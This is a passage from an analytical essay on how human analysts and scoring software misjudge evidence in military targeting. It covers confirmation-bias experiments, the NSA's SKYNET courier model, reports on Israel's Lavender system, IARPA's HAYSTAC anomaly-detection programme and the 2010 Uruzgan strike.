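Given the same proposed attacks, this system's memory can never cause it to permit an attack it would otherwise have blocked. A missing entry therefore leaves the target no worse off than if the system had no memory, while a false entry prevents the force from making a lawful attack.

Even a poor list could then save lives. Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposed attacks are wrongful, and the memory blocks 10 of those and 4 of the 80 lawful ones. Of the 86 attacks that go ahead, 10 are wrongful, so the share of wrongful attacks falls from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent. The gain could disappear if commanders came to rely on the check and considered more proposals. With twice as many proposals of the same quality, 20 wrongful attacks would again go ahead.

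The proposal leaves open what justifies the attack. If A uses only current facts, the system will block nearly all signature strikes, as a cautious check without memory would. If a human supplies the justification, the original problem recurs in the human's judgement, and the program can correct it only when the reason for holding fire is on its list.

It is also hard to separate using the past to block an attack from using it to justify one. Suppose a man surrenders, later opens fire, stops, and is standing still when the drone is ready to attack. To permit the attack, the program has to use his past hostile act to cancel his past surrender, which means using the past against him. A strict rule that the past can only block attacks would keep protecting him until he fired again. That may be tolerable for a drone with no crew aboard, but less so for soldiers near him, and an enemy who learned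 the rule could exploit it with false surrenders. Designers could instead allow only a human to cancel the protection.

The absence of an event raises the same difficulty. A finding that "no child has entered the house today" helps to justify a strike, even though checking for this seems like a safety measure. A block-only system would have to treat hours when nobody was watching the house as a reason to wait, and someone would still have to decide how many unwatched hours are too many.

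### Models that process the whole recording

A more ambitious reply is to do without the list. Software that takes in raw video or long text records could keep everything and select what is relevant when a question arises. This answers part of the objection. When the prisoner mentions the stones, an analyst could use the software to search ten days of footage for a man stacking them. Large models also contain much everyday knowledge about shepherds, midwives and weddings, which Dennett's robots lacked.

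Some selection remains. The recording contains only what the camera captured. A week of video at 30 frames a second is about 18 million frames, and a system that examined only one frame each second would discard more than 17 million of them. If a man places a stone in half a second, such a system has about an even chance of catching him doing it, although the finished pile would stay visible for longer. Systems that turn video into written summaries discard more, and the model determines what is left out, possibly by criteria that nobody knows.

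Schieman also warns that software trained on examples of lawful behaviour, without any explicit statement of the law, might learn something close to the rule against targeting civilians but with exceptions that no lawyer would accept. Inspecting the trained network may not reveal them. He argues, too, that such systems do worse as new cases depart from their training data. He allows that larger models may gain new abilities, so this second objection may weaken with time. Hidden exceptions would remain a concern for any model that its users could not inspect.

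Tests that pair a long video with a question measure only part of what a targeting decision requires. A question such as "Which man carried the red bag?" tests whether a model can find a detail that someone already knows is important. It doesn't test whether the model would detect the bag unprompted, or identify it as important once a later report made it so. Anyone can also check the answer by watching the video, whereas the footage may not be enough to establish whether the man with the bag is a fighter.

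A closer test would give a model two long recordings that end in the same scene, then supply a fact that makes an earlier detail decisive in only one of them. Without mentioning the detail, the examiners would check whether the model changed its assessment in the right case, kept it the same in the other, and reported when the camera had been pointed elsewhere. They would need to know the truth about each person from a source other than the video, which is possible with actors or a simulation but rare in a war.

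## Experiments on people who judge evidence as it arrives

An experimenter who cannot establish the truth about a suspect can control the evidence instead. If people receive equal support for two answers and still grow more confident in one, the extra confidence probably comes from how they read the evidence. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) tested army intelligence analysts this way in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*.

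Working in pairs, the analysts read a battlefield scenario, chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports and gave a new estimate after each round. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. At the end, the analysts rated all 45 reports from −2 to +2, according to how strongly each one contradicted or supported the route they thought most likely.

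Confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route a pair had first chosen. The analysts usually recognised that a contrary report counted against their view, but they gave it less weight than a supporting one. They often treated contrary reports as neutral, and sometimes as enemy deception.

A modest imbalance in weighting can have a large effect. Suppose an analyst is 60 per cent sure of one of two routes. Each supporting report should double the odds, each contrary report should halve them, and reports arrive in rounds of three supporting and three contrary. After three rounds, a fair reader is still 60 per cent sure. An analyst who reads every report and understands which way it points, but gives contrary reports half their proper weight, divides the odds by about 1.4 instead of 2 and becomes 81 per cent sure after one round and 97 per cent sure after three.

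Suspecting deception isn't always a mistake, since armies do plant false reports. It becomes one when analysts suspect only the reports that contradict them.

### A replication with 60 pieces of evidence

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, could find no other study of confirmation bias in a task this complex, so they set out to repeat the result. Their 24 volunteers worked for a research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. In one sitting of up to two hours, they read 60 items about an explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. The Navy had considered three causes: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, static electricity had set off the powder, or a gun captain had hidden an incendiary device. Nobody has settled which is right. After each round of 15 items, the volunteers divided 100 points among the three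 causes.

The more points volunteers had given to a cause, the more strongly they tended to rate the next round's evidence in its favour. The correlation was about 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers thought some of the evidence clearly counted for or against a cause, and volunteers reversed its direction in only 14 of 984 ratings. Without those 14 ratings, the correlation for this evidence was 0.39. As in the earlier study, people mostly saw which way the evidence pointed and then discounted the evidence they did not favour.

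The correlation could arise even if favouring a cause did not affect how people rated the evidence for it. For example, an engineer's knowledge of static electricity might lead them both to favour that cause and to rate the evidence for it highly. The statistical test also pooled 216 pairs of scores from only 24 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

A related experiment by Carlson and Russo used six pieces of evidence in a legal case. Newswise reported that 85 per cent of their 148 prospective jurors distorted new evidence to some extent in favour of whichever verdict they thought was ahead, and that the distortion grew with their confidence. Random errors alone would push about half the jurors in that direction, so the 85 per cent should be compared with 50 per cent. The jurors distorted the evidence about twice as much as students did.

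Cheikes and colleagues mention several simpler laboratory tasks in which other researchers did not find the bias or were able to reduce it. The studies with soldiers and analysts are more relevant to surveillance, but their participants also judged short written items that somebody had already selected. An analyst watching a house must first decide what counts as an item.

### The same information in a different order

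The order of events can matter a great deal to a targeting decision, as when a man surrenders and then fires, but the order in which reports reach an analyst should matter much less. If each report is dated, an analyst who reads Tuesday's report before Monday's should reach the same conclusion as one who reads them in order, because if one report doubles the odds and the other halves them, the result is the same either way.

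Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested trained Patriot air-defence officers in the missile system's simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the officers identified aircraft differently and made different decisions about engaging them when the same information arrived in a different order.

*Demonstrating the Effect of Context on Order Effects* (Adelman, 1997) reports that early information dominated when the officers could explain the latest information away. When they couldn't, late information dominated or order made no difference. Both individuals and two-person teams reinterpreted the same facts in this way. An established model of belief revision had predicted that the latest information would always dominate in a short series of conflicting reports.

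Suppose an officer already thinks an aircraft is hostile when it turns into a corridor reserved for friendly flights. He might decide that the pilot is using the corridor as cover. If he had seen the aircraft in the corridor first, he might have assumed it was friendly and blamed its later odd behaviour on a broken radio.

The simulator task resembles a strike decision in its equipment, its trained participants and the choice they faced, but it was shorter, with only five critical pieces of information. A week of surveillance could strengthen the effect, because analysts would have more material from which to build an explanation, or weaken it, because they would have time to look at the evidence again. The experiment can't show which would happen.

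### Choosing where to look

Drone crews also decide what evidence to collect. *Countering Positive Confirmation Biases in Command Teams* (Chia, 2005) studied this choice with 48 officers, mostly majors, who had graduated from Singapore's command and staff college. They worked in teams of four, each officer playing a battalion commander whose brigade commander had just died. A map of 64 squares showed some enemy tanks, and the scenario encouraged the officers to believe these were the only ones. They had one drone flight left and could photograph ten squares before deciding whether to attack or withdraw. Each officer made a plan alone, and then the team agreed on one.

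The officers made 144 individual plans. On average, they devoted about 69 per cent of the effort to tanks already on the map and the rest to places where undetected tanks might be. In more than 40 plans, all or nearly all of the effort went to known tanks. The share for known tanks was about 80 per cent when the tanks were close and 60 per cent when they were far away.

Chia treats any share above half as confirmation bias, and uses closeness as a stand-in for stress. Both choices are questionable. Even a calm commander has good reason to watch tanks that could soon open fire. Chia later assumes that a 70–30 split would be adequate, and by that standard the average plan was almost exactly right. The plans that ignored the rest of the map are better evidence of a problem.

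Looking where one expects to find something can also be efficient. Chia cites the psychologists Klayman and Ha, who argued that a working hypothesis guides a search better than chance. The danger for surveillance is that analysts may later treat the absence of contrary evidence as meaningful when they never looked for any.

### Missing things during a long watch

People who watch a screen for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to laboratory experiments that Mackworth published in 1948. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a result in which detection fell by 15 per cent within 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

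An observer may detect fewer real events because they have become less able to tell them from harmless ones, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity, or because they have become more reluctant to report anything. Suppose an analyst starts a shift by reporting 84 of every 100 real events and 16 of every 100 harmless ones, but later reports only 69 of every 100 real events. Under the standard statistical model, an analyst who has only become more cautious will also report fewer harmless events, about 7 in 100. Telling this analyst to report anything doubtful can restore the original performance. An analyst who has lost sensitivity may still report 16 of every 100 harmless events, and could return to reporting 84 of every 100 real events only by also reporting about 31 of every 100 harmless ones.

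It is less clear how much this matters at work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in one medical database, but only four in real workplaces. Two were on radar, one on baggage screening and one on breast cancer screening. One radar study found a decline after 30 minutes in operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes in those searching for aircraft, but did not report its number of participants. The other, which mixed simulated data into live air traffic, found no decline in 16 operators.

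None of the four involved drone video. Drone analysts often work in crews and can rewind a recording, which should help them recover missed events. But an analyst watching a house may not know in advance which events will matter, whereas a radar operator knows what a submarine echo looks like. Mistakes are also hard to discover. If an analyst misses a family entering a house in the sixth hour, the log will record the house as empty, and the later video may contain nothing that reveals the mistake.

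Researchers could test the effect of a prior label directly by showing the same footage to two groups of drone analysts, telling only one group that the man in it is a suspected fighter, and asking both what he is carrying. No published study of drone analysts seems to have done this. The experiments with written reports make an effect plausible, but they measured how much weight people gave to a statement, not whether they would mistake a shovel for a rifle.

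### Advice from software

Software can also supply the label, and people who receive its advice can err by trusting it too much (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both errors with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after a recommendation from a human or an AI system.

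Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how much they relied on the advice. A short introduction to AI could therefore make staff more likely to over-rely on it, though the study compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone.

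The participants were members of the public, and their mistakes did not kill anyone. They could check the advice against the aircraft in front of them. An analyst who receives the label "probable fighter", derived from a month of a man's movements, can't check it by looking at him. To reject the label, the analyst has to go back through the record or trust some other source. This difficulty could make people rely on the software more than they did in the experiment, or it could make experienced staff warier of it.

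No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how targeting staff respond to AI advice based on days of surveillance. A useful experiment would include cases in which the software was wrong and record how often people caught the error. How often they accept advice means little by itself, because they should accept it when the software is right.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

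The best-known remedy in intelligence work is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which former CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. Analysts draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and score how well each piece fits each explanation. For example, if a van's night visits to a house fit a bomb workshop and a trader's store equally well, the row shows that the visits can't help analysts choose between the two. Analysts are meant to concentrate on evidence against each explanation.

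Cheikes and colleagues had half of their 24 volunteers use the method. The correlation between prior confidence and the rating of new evidence was 0.28 with the method and 0.36 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation was 0.19 for the seven who used the method and 0.77 for the five who didn't. The method made no significant difference to the experienced analysts, for whom it was designed.

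These subgroups are very small, and the researchers had not planned to compare them, since they hadn't chosen volunteers for their experience. The experienced analysts did show less bias overall. The timing of the ratings also differed, because volunteers using the method rated each item as they read it and the others rated everything at the end. An earlier experiment by Folker had similarly mixed results, with the method helping intelligence analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another.

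The table also covers only explanations somebody has thought of, so it can leave out the midwife just as a program's fixed list can.

Chia tried to improve team discussions with two displays. One showed where the officers' drone plans overlapped and differed, and the other combined the plans without marking the differences. The combined display seemed to lead teams to search more of the map, while the display of differences seemed to shift their attention from nearby tanks to distant ones. But Chia had to relax the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance to 25 per cent to count the result, so a difference of this size would appear fairly often even if the displays had no effect. In a trial run, the display of differences led officers to neglect the squares they agreed on, even though they might have chosen the same square for different and possibly bad reasons.

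Without either display, the teams ended up roughly halfway between their most and least cautious members. Teams can compromise this way when they have to share out ten photographs, but not when they have to decide whether to fire. Assigning a colleague to argue that the man is a civilian might make the team examine the case properly, but it might also become a formality in which everyone expects the colleague to lose. No published experiment seems to have tested this with people who were following a target over days.

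Another option is to delay the label, though nobody seems to have tested this directly in surveillance. One analyst would describe what a man does without knowing that an informant had named him, and a colleague would then combine that description with the tip. This would stop the tip from counting twice. Suppose the tip gives the man a one in four chance of being a fighter, and he then hands over a bag, which fighters and civilians do equally often. If the tip leads the analyst to judge the handover three times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian, the analyst's estimate wrongly rises from 25 to 50 per cent. However, an analyst who hasn't heard the tip may leave out a detail that matters only to someone who has, as with the shepherd's pile of stones.

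## Software that scores people by their behaviour over time

An analyst who counts one tip twice makes a man look more dangerous than he is, and a program that scores everyone in a region can make the same mistake about thousands of people at once.

Take a population in which one person in 1,000 is a fighter, and a set of suspicious acts that are each three times as likely from a fighter as from anyone else. The odds that a given person is a fighter start at 1 to 999, and each independent act multiplies them by 3. After k acts:

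odds = 3ᵏ / 999

Six acts multiply the odds by 729, which raises the probability to about 42 per cent. The person is still more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, and the probability passes 90 per cent only after nine such acts. If the six acts reflect only two independent facts, the odds are 9 to 999 and the probability stays below 1 per cent.

One fact about a person's life can explain several suspicious signs. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story whose makers say the technology in it is real, software gives a man called Christo a score of seven out of ten, enough to class him as an enemy soldier. Many of his social media contacts are soldiers, he has phoned soldiers six times, and he has travelled near a base three times. Having a brother in the army could explain nearly all of this.

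Watching someone for longer helps only as far as it adds independent evidence, and it can do harm if a program records suspicious acts but ignores the days without them. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is a fighter, and that fighters do something suspicious on 30 per cent of days and other people on 10 per cent. Over 60 days, an average civilian does so six times, and a program that counted only those acts would give him a 42 per cent chance of being a fighter. But each of the 54 days without a suspicious act is more typical of a civilian, and multiplies the odds that he is a fighter by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the days are independent, the correct probability is roughly one in a million.

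In practice, the designers of such a program have to estimate a ratio like three to one from records of known fighters, and they may have very few records.

### SKYNET's search for al-Qaeda couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced this problem when its SKYNET program searched Pakistani phone records for people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The analysts started from the phones of a few known couriers and looked for other people who used phones in similar ways. They worked from metadata, which shows where and when people used their phones and whom they contacted, but not what they said. They scored every phone that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million in total.

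A second set of slides, also published by The Intercept, lists the kinds of behaviour that interested the NSA. Some concerned travel, such as going from Peshawar to Lahore and back within a month, visiting Peshawar every other Sunday, or staying somewhere overnight. Others concerned phone use, such as swapping SIM cards or handsets, often turning the phone off, or receiving calls but making none. The courier program used 80 such measurements for each phone.

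The analysts had only seven examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity. They trained the program on six, checked whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, and repeated this for each of the seven. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

Their first method averaged the known couriers' measurements and looked for phones close to the average. They then tried a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on each phone. To get more examples, they searched NSA reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The table applies the false-alarm rates on the slides to all 55 million phones. Each rate is for a setting at which the program missed half of the known couriers.

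| Method | Stated false-alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged out of 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier, all measurements | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| Random forest trained on the known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with the extra numbers | 0.008% | 4,400 |

If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the best version would find 50 of them and wrongly flag 4,400 other phones, so about 1 per cent of the flagged phones would belong to couriers. Some accounts, including the one in E-International Relations, give a figure of 15,000 people because they apply the lowest false-positive rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the phones the NSA scored.

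The rates are uncertain because they rest on so few cases. A rate of 0.008 per cent in a sample of 100,000 means eight phones, and the miss rate comes from only seven known couriers. If the program found four of the seven, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would find runs from about 18 to 90 per cent. The extra phone numbers also slightly worsened another score in the NSA's table, which measures how close to the top of the list the program placed the known couriers. Because analysts had selected those numbers partly for their interesting travel, the program may have learned what interested analysts as well as how couriers behave.

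### Patrick Ball's criticism and the reply

Patrick Ball, a data scientist and research director at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reviewed the slides for the technology site Ars Technica. He told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the NSA had trained it on too few cases, which were also unrepresentative, and had not tested it adequately. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his warning that a test is worthless if it uses the records the model was trained on.

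The NSA's analysts partly addressed this warning by holding back each known courier in turn, but this addresses it fully only if the seven examples were unconnected. If one courier had used two of the phones, or two couriers had travelled together, the program would have trained on a near copy of the phone it was supposed to find. Ball's point about unrepresentative cases is harder to address, because the examples came from couriers who had already been identified, and couriers who stay hidden may behave differently.

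The highest-scoring phone that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and gives his number on a US terrorism watch list, so officials had apparently listed him before SKYNET scored him. Zaidan told The Intercept (2015) that he "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called him a first-class reporter and said any journalist with his contacts would look suspect.

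If Zaidan was telling the truth, the program had measured his behaviour correctly, and the error was in how that behaviour was interpreted. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda may travel to the same cities as its couriers and contact some of the same people. The slide also listed Al Jazeera as his employer, so the analysts had an innocent explanation available.

They were encouraged that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. They estimated that 500 phones picked at random would have included fewer than one monitored phone, so the program was much better than chance at finding people who interested the agency. But monitoring a phone doesn't make its owner a courier, and if earlier analysts had chosen whom to monitor by similar travel patterns, the match adds little independent support. Anyone the NSA was monitoring by mistake would also have counted as a success.

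None of this shows that SKYNET chose anyone for a drone strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether and how SKYNET's results had entered targeting decisions. In Just Security's view, metadata was probably one of several sources that analysts and commanders used. It is also unlikely that every match became a target, because Popular Science put the total killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below the 99,000 false alarms at the higher rate. A courier can also be more useful alive, as when the CIA found bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one.

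The government has not ruled out a connection either. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept what it did about the people SKYNET identified.

A false lead matters less if it only prompts an analyst to take a closer look. The second set of slides calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports. It also tells analysts to find out which phones were at a suspect's meeting places, look for shared contacts and handsets, and repeat the procedure with the phones they find. An analyst who applied these steps to a journalist could turn the journalist's sources, colleagues and driver into new leads.

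### What officers told reporters about Lavender

The scores attributed to Lavender, an Israeli military system, were much more directly linked to attacks. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of the system by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) summarised the claims but could not verify them. Lavender reportedly learned from data on known militants, scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

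The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender after a check found it was 90 per cent accurate. According to Ynetnews, intelligence staff had taken a random sample of Lavender's predictions and tried to confirm them. If the figure means that 90 per cent of the people Lavender marked were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not.

This average can hide large differences within the list. If the software was right about 98 per cent of the 10,000 highest-scoring people and 87 per cent of the other 27,000, its accuracy across the list would still be about 90 per cent. An army that wanted more targets would have to go further down the list, where errors are more frequent. The figure also depends on how staff confirmed the predictions. If they relied on the same phone records and contacts as the software, they could have confirmed its mistakes.

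Officers reportedly had little chance to catch the errors. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure he was male. At that pace, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

Checking a target's sex can catch only one kind of mistake. It can't show that a man phones a militant because they are cousins, since the evidence would be in months of records the officer hasn't opened. An officer who sees only a score and a sex is much like Arkin's governor, which receives the label "combatant" as an input. According to the copy of the +972 report in the AI Incident Database, the army knew that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

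The same report says that the army usually attacked the marked men at home, often at night with their families present. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a second tool, "Where's Daddy?", which purports to show when a target is in a particular place so that forces can attack him there. If both accounts are right, one wrong score could have endangered a whole household, and accurate tracking would have increased the danger.

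War also changes the behaviour that such software measures. On 13 October 2023 Israel told more than a million people in northern Gaza to move south within 24 hours. If Lavender treated a change of address or phone as a sign of militancy, the displacement could have raised many civilians' scores unless the army adjusted the model.

### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF, Israel's military, told The Guardian that it had no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of operatives its forces could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The military also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

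UPI (2024) questioned the distinction between a database of operatives and a list of targets, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. The distinction could still matter, because an analyst can check a record that an informant named a man twice, but can check a score of 83 only if the software also shows the reasons for it.

The two accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. Their claims about human review are easier to reconcile, because an army can require independent examination in its directives while officers under pressure skip it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, suggests that the reported haste came from automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce targets. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said that superiors were always demanding more targets.

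Little has emerged since then to establish how often Lavender was wrong. A later legal analysis at the Lieber Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point, still relies on media reports to describe the system. It also discusses Israel's use of facial recognition in Gaza, which unnamed officials had confirmed to The New York Times. Facial recognition could help establish that a man is the person on file, but it could not show whether the information in the file is correct.

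In November 2025 +972 Magazine reported that at least 98 Palestinians had died in Israeli custody since the war began, and that a leaked Israeli intelligence database indicated that dozens of them were civilians. Those deaths are a separate matter from Lavender's targets, but the leak suggests that Israeli intelligence keeps records that an investigator could use to check Lavender's scores. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

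### HAYSTAC and the search for unusual movement

SKYNET looked for people who resembled known members of a group, and so did Lavender if the officers described it correctly. Anomaly detection works without known members, because the software learns what is normal for a person or place and reports departures from it. This automates what soldiers and drone crews do when they build a baseline by watching.

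The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funds work on this through its HAYSTAC (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization) programme. A contract notice in SAM Daily (2022) planned 48 months of work from about October 2022. ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023) described the programme's goal as modelling how people move around the world and raising alerts about "concerning anomalies".

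IARPA's reason for the programme is that analysts often cannot see the event they care about, but may be able to see the changes it causes in people's movements. IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* argues that to recognise subtle changes, software needs a detailed picture of normal activity at different hours, on different days and for different kinds of people. Existing models were good enough to study how a disease spreads or a population migrates, but too coarse to pick up these changes.

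IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2026) describes a programme in which researchers simulate the everyday movements of a population, insert a specific activity and try to separate it from the background. The agency also hopes to learn how much privacy people can expect when many devices record where they go. A method that hides an inserted activity well might also help ordinary people avoid standing out.

The detection rate in such a contest depends on both the detector and how well the journeys are hidden. *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (2024) describes a HAYSTAC system that generates realistic journeys and has advanced to independent government testing. Its developers acknowledge that it ignored the time of day, so a detector that considered the time would find its journeys easily. A detector that did well against this system might therefore do much worse against a person who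 kept normal hours.

### How researchers plant anomalies

Researchers plant anomalies because they have few real ones to test on. To label a real case, they would need someone's private movement records and reliable confirmation of what that person was doing. *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives this as the reason large public datasets of verified cases are hard to obtain.

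The simplest method is to insert odd events at random, as in *NUMOSIM* (2024), a simulated dataset that several later tests use. *Urban Anomalies* (2024), another simulation, offers more structured methods, which assign abnormal behaviour centrally, spread it through the population like an infectious disease, or trigger it when simulated people interact with certain places. The number of anomalies ranges from 3 to 966, depending on the scenario.

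*IBAD* (2026) partly uses real GPS records, which cover 70 people over 6,490 person-days. It uses map data and a language model to guess what each person was doing at each stop, and sorts the stops into 18 kinds of activity. It then creates anomalies by replacing one day in a person's record with another day, either their own or someone else's, so some anomalies are things the person really did on a different date. A detector succeeds if it finds the replacement.

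Red teams, independent groups that try to defeat a system, provide a harder test. For the *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image* study, a red team planted anomalies in a simulation of Tokyo and kept its rules secret from the detector's builders, which prevented them from tuning their software to those anomalies. But two of the study's four benchmarks came from the same private Tokyo source, so good results on them may not carry over to other cities.

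*Uncertainty-aware Human Mobility Modeling and Anomaly Detection* (2024) also used red teams, and distinguished between one-off departures from routine and lasting changes of habit. The distinction matters for surveillance over weeks, because a lasting change eventually becomes the new routine. A program that updates its baseline quickly will soon stop reporting the change, even if the person has started visiting a bomb workshop, while one that updates slowly will keep raising alarms about something as ordinary as a new job.

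Tests also tend to start from a cleaner baseline than analysts have in war. One of the datasets used in *Back to Bayesics* (2024) has a month of purely normal activity before the period with anomalies. Analysts who start watching a town in the middle of a conflict can't be sure that any month of their record is free of enemy activity.

### False alarms when anomalies are rare

A detection rate is of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. *Back to Bayesics* uses measures that cover all possible thresholds, because a threshold that works on one dataset may not work well on another when anomalies are very rare. These measures are a fair way to compare programs, but an agency that uses a program has to choose a threshold, and that choice determines how many people it wrongly flags.

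A common measure of such a program's accuracy is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen anomaly higher than a randomly chosen normal event. Under the standard statistical model, a program that does so 95 per cent of the time would find only half of the anomalies if its users accepted false alarms on 1 per cent of normal events.

One of the simulated Los Angeles datasets in the *Uncertainty-aware* study covers 20,000 people over two months. Of its 3.43 million events, 3,468 are anomalies, or about one in 1,000. On this dataset, the imagined program would correctly flag about 1,700 events and wrongly flag about 34,000, so roughly one alarm in 21 would be right.

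The false alarms also build up over time. Each simulated person produces about 170 events in the two months. If the false alarms are independent, about 82 per cent of people with no anomalies would set off at least one. Watching for longer would push the figure closer to 100 per cent.

An agency could respond by ignoring anyone with only one or two alarms. That works well against random errors, but not when one change in a person's life sets off many alarms. A nurse who moves to night shifts leaves home at an unusual hour, travels on empty roads and sleeps through the day. Each alarm correctly flags unusual behaviour, but they all result from her change of shift.

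### Why unusual does not mean hostile

Even a program that identified unusual behaviour perfectly would mostly flag innocent people. In a town of 10,000 people where each person has one unusual day in every 100, an average of 100 people a day would behave unusually, for reasons such as a funeral, a sick child or a lost job. If one of those 100 were preparing an attack, the program would flag him along with 99 people who were no threat.

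Hostile behaviour can also be routine. If a courier has travelled to Peshawar every other Sunday for years, a program that compares him only with his own past would not flag the trip. SKYNET might flag him because his behaviour resembles that of other couriers. SKYNET ranked Zaidan at the top, but a program that looks for changes in habit might have ignored his reporting trips, which were probably routine as well.

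Using both kinds of software would narrow the list, since a person would have to resemble a known courier and also have changed his habits. But it would miss the courier with the settled routine, and it would still flag a journalist who had just started to cover al-Qaeda.

The tests with planted anomalies can't measure this problem, because a program passes whenever it finds what the researchers inserted. A red team could instead plant pairs of records with identical movements, such as those of a man who visits a bridge on four nights to plan a bombing and a man who goes there to fish. A program that reads only their movements has to give both men the same score. It would need another source to tell them apart, such as a camera that could show the fishing rod or a neighbour who knew the man.

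## Two strikes that followed hours of watching: Uruzgan 2010 and Kabul 2021

Extra sources help only if the people who combine them let new evidence change their minds. Before the strikes in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in 2010 and in Kabul in 2021, US forces had hours of live video, other intelligence and several teams to interpret it. Both times they killed civilians whose ordinary behaviour they had mistaken for preparations to attack. Military investigators later reconstructed both decisions, so we can compare what the cameras showed with what the teams concluded.

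### Three vehicles on the road to Khod

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 21 February 2010, helicopters dropped twelve US Special Forces soldiers and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers near Khod, a village in Uruzgan. They had come to look for a bomb factory, but their orders didn't let them start searching until 6:15. While they waited, they picked up Taliban radio messages calling fighters to gather. At 4:54 the crew of a gunship overhead found vehicles five or six kilometres to the north, heading south with their headlights on.

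The three vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. The passengers included students, shopkeepers, men hoping to find work in Iran and families going to see doctors or relatives.

The Special Forces captain, as ground force commander, had to decide whether to attack. He could not see the vehicles and had not brought a receiver for drone video, so he relied on what his air controller heard by radio from a Predator crew in Nevada. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed messages to the crew, but had no direct link to the controller.

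The geographer Derek Gregory has reconstructed the night in three blog posts, the first of which is *Under Afghan Skies (1)* on Geographical Imaginations. He worked from the Army's investigation file of more than 2,000 pages, which the Pentagon released in 2011 after the American Civil Liberties Union went to court. The drone video remains secret, and the file has no interview with the sensor operator, who controlled the camera.

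The rules of engagement allowed the commander to attack in self-defence before anyone fired if the people in the vehicles showed "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. Under US rules since 2005, "imminent" had not necessarily meant "immediate". According to *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), the people involved tried to meet this standard by finding weapons, ruling out the presence of women and children, and describing the vehicles' movements as tactical.

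| Time (a.m.) | What the sensors showed | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 4:54–5:13 | Vehicles full of people drive towards Khod and stop. | The people are "moving tactically". |
| 5:24 | Some men stand apart from the others during a stop. | Lookouts are guarding a Taliban commander. |
| 5:34–5:41 | A man may have a rifle, children stand near an SUV, and there seems to be a scuffle in the pickup. | The group is armed and may be using human shields. |
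| 6:17 | The passengers get out and pray at dawn. | This is how the Taliban behave. |
| About 6:55 | The vehicles turn west after two US jets fly over. | They are trying to outflank the troops in Khod. |
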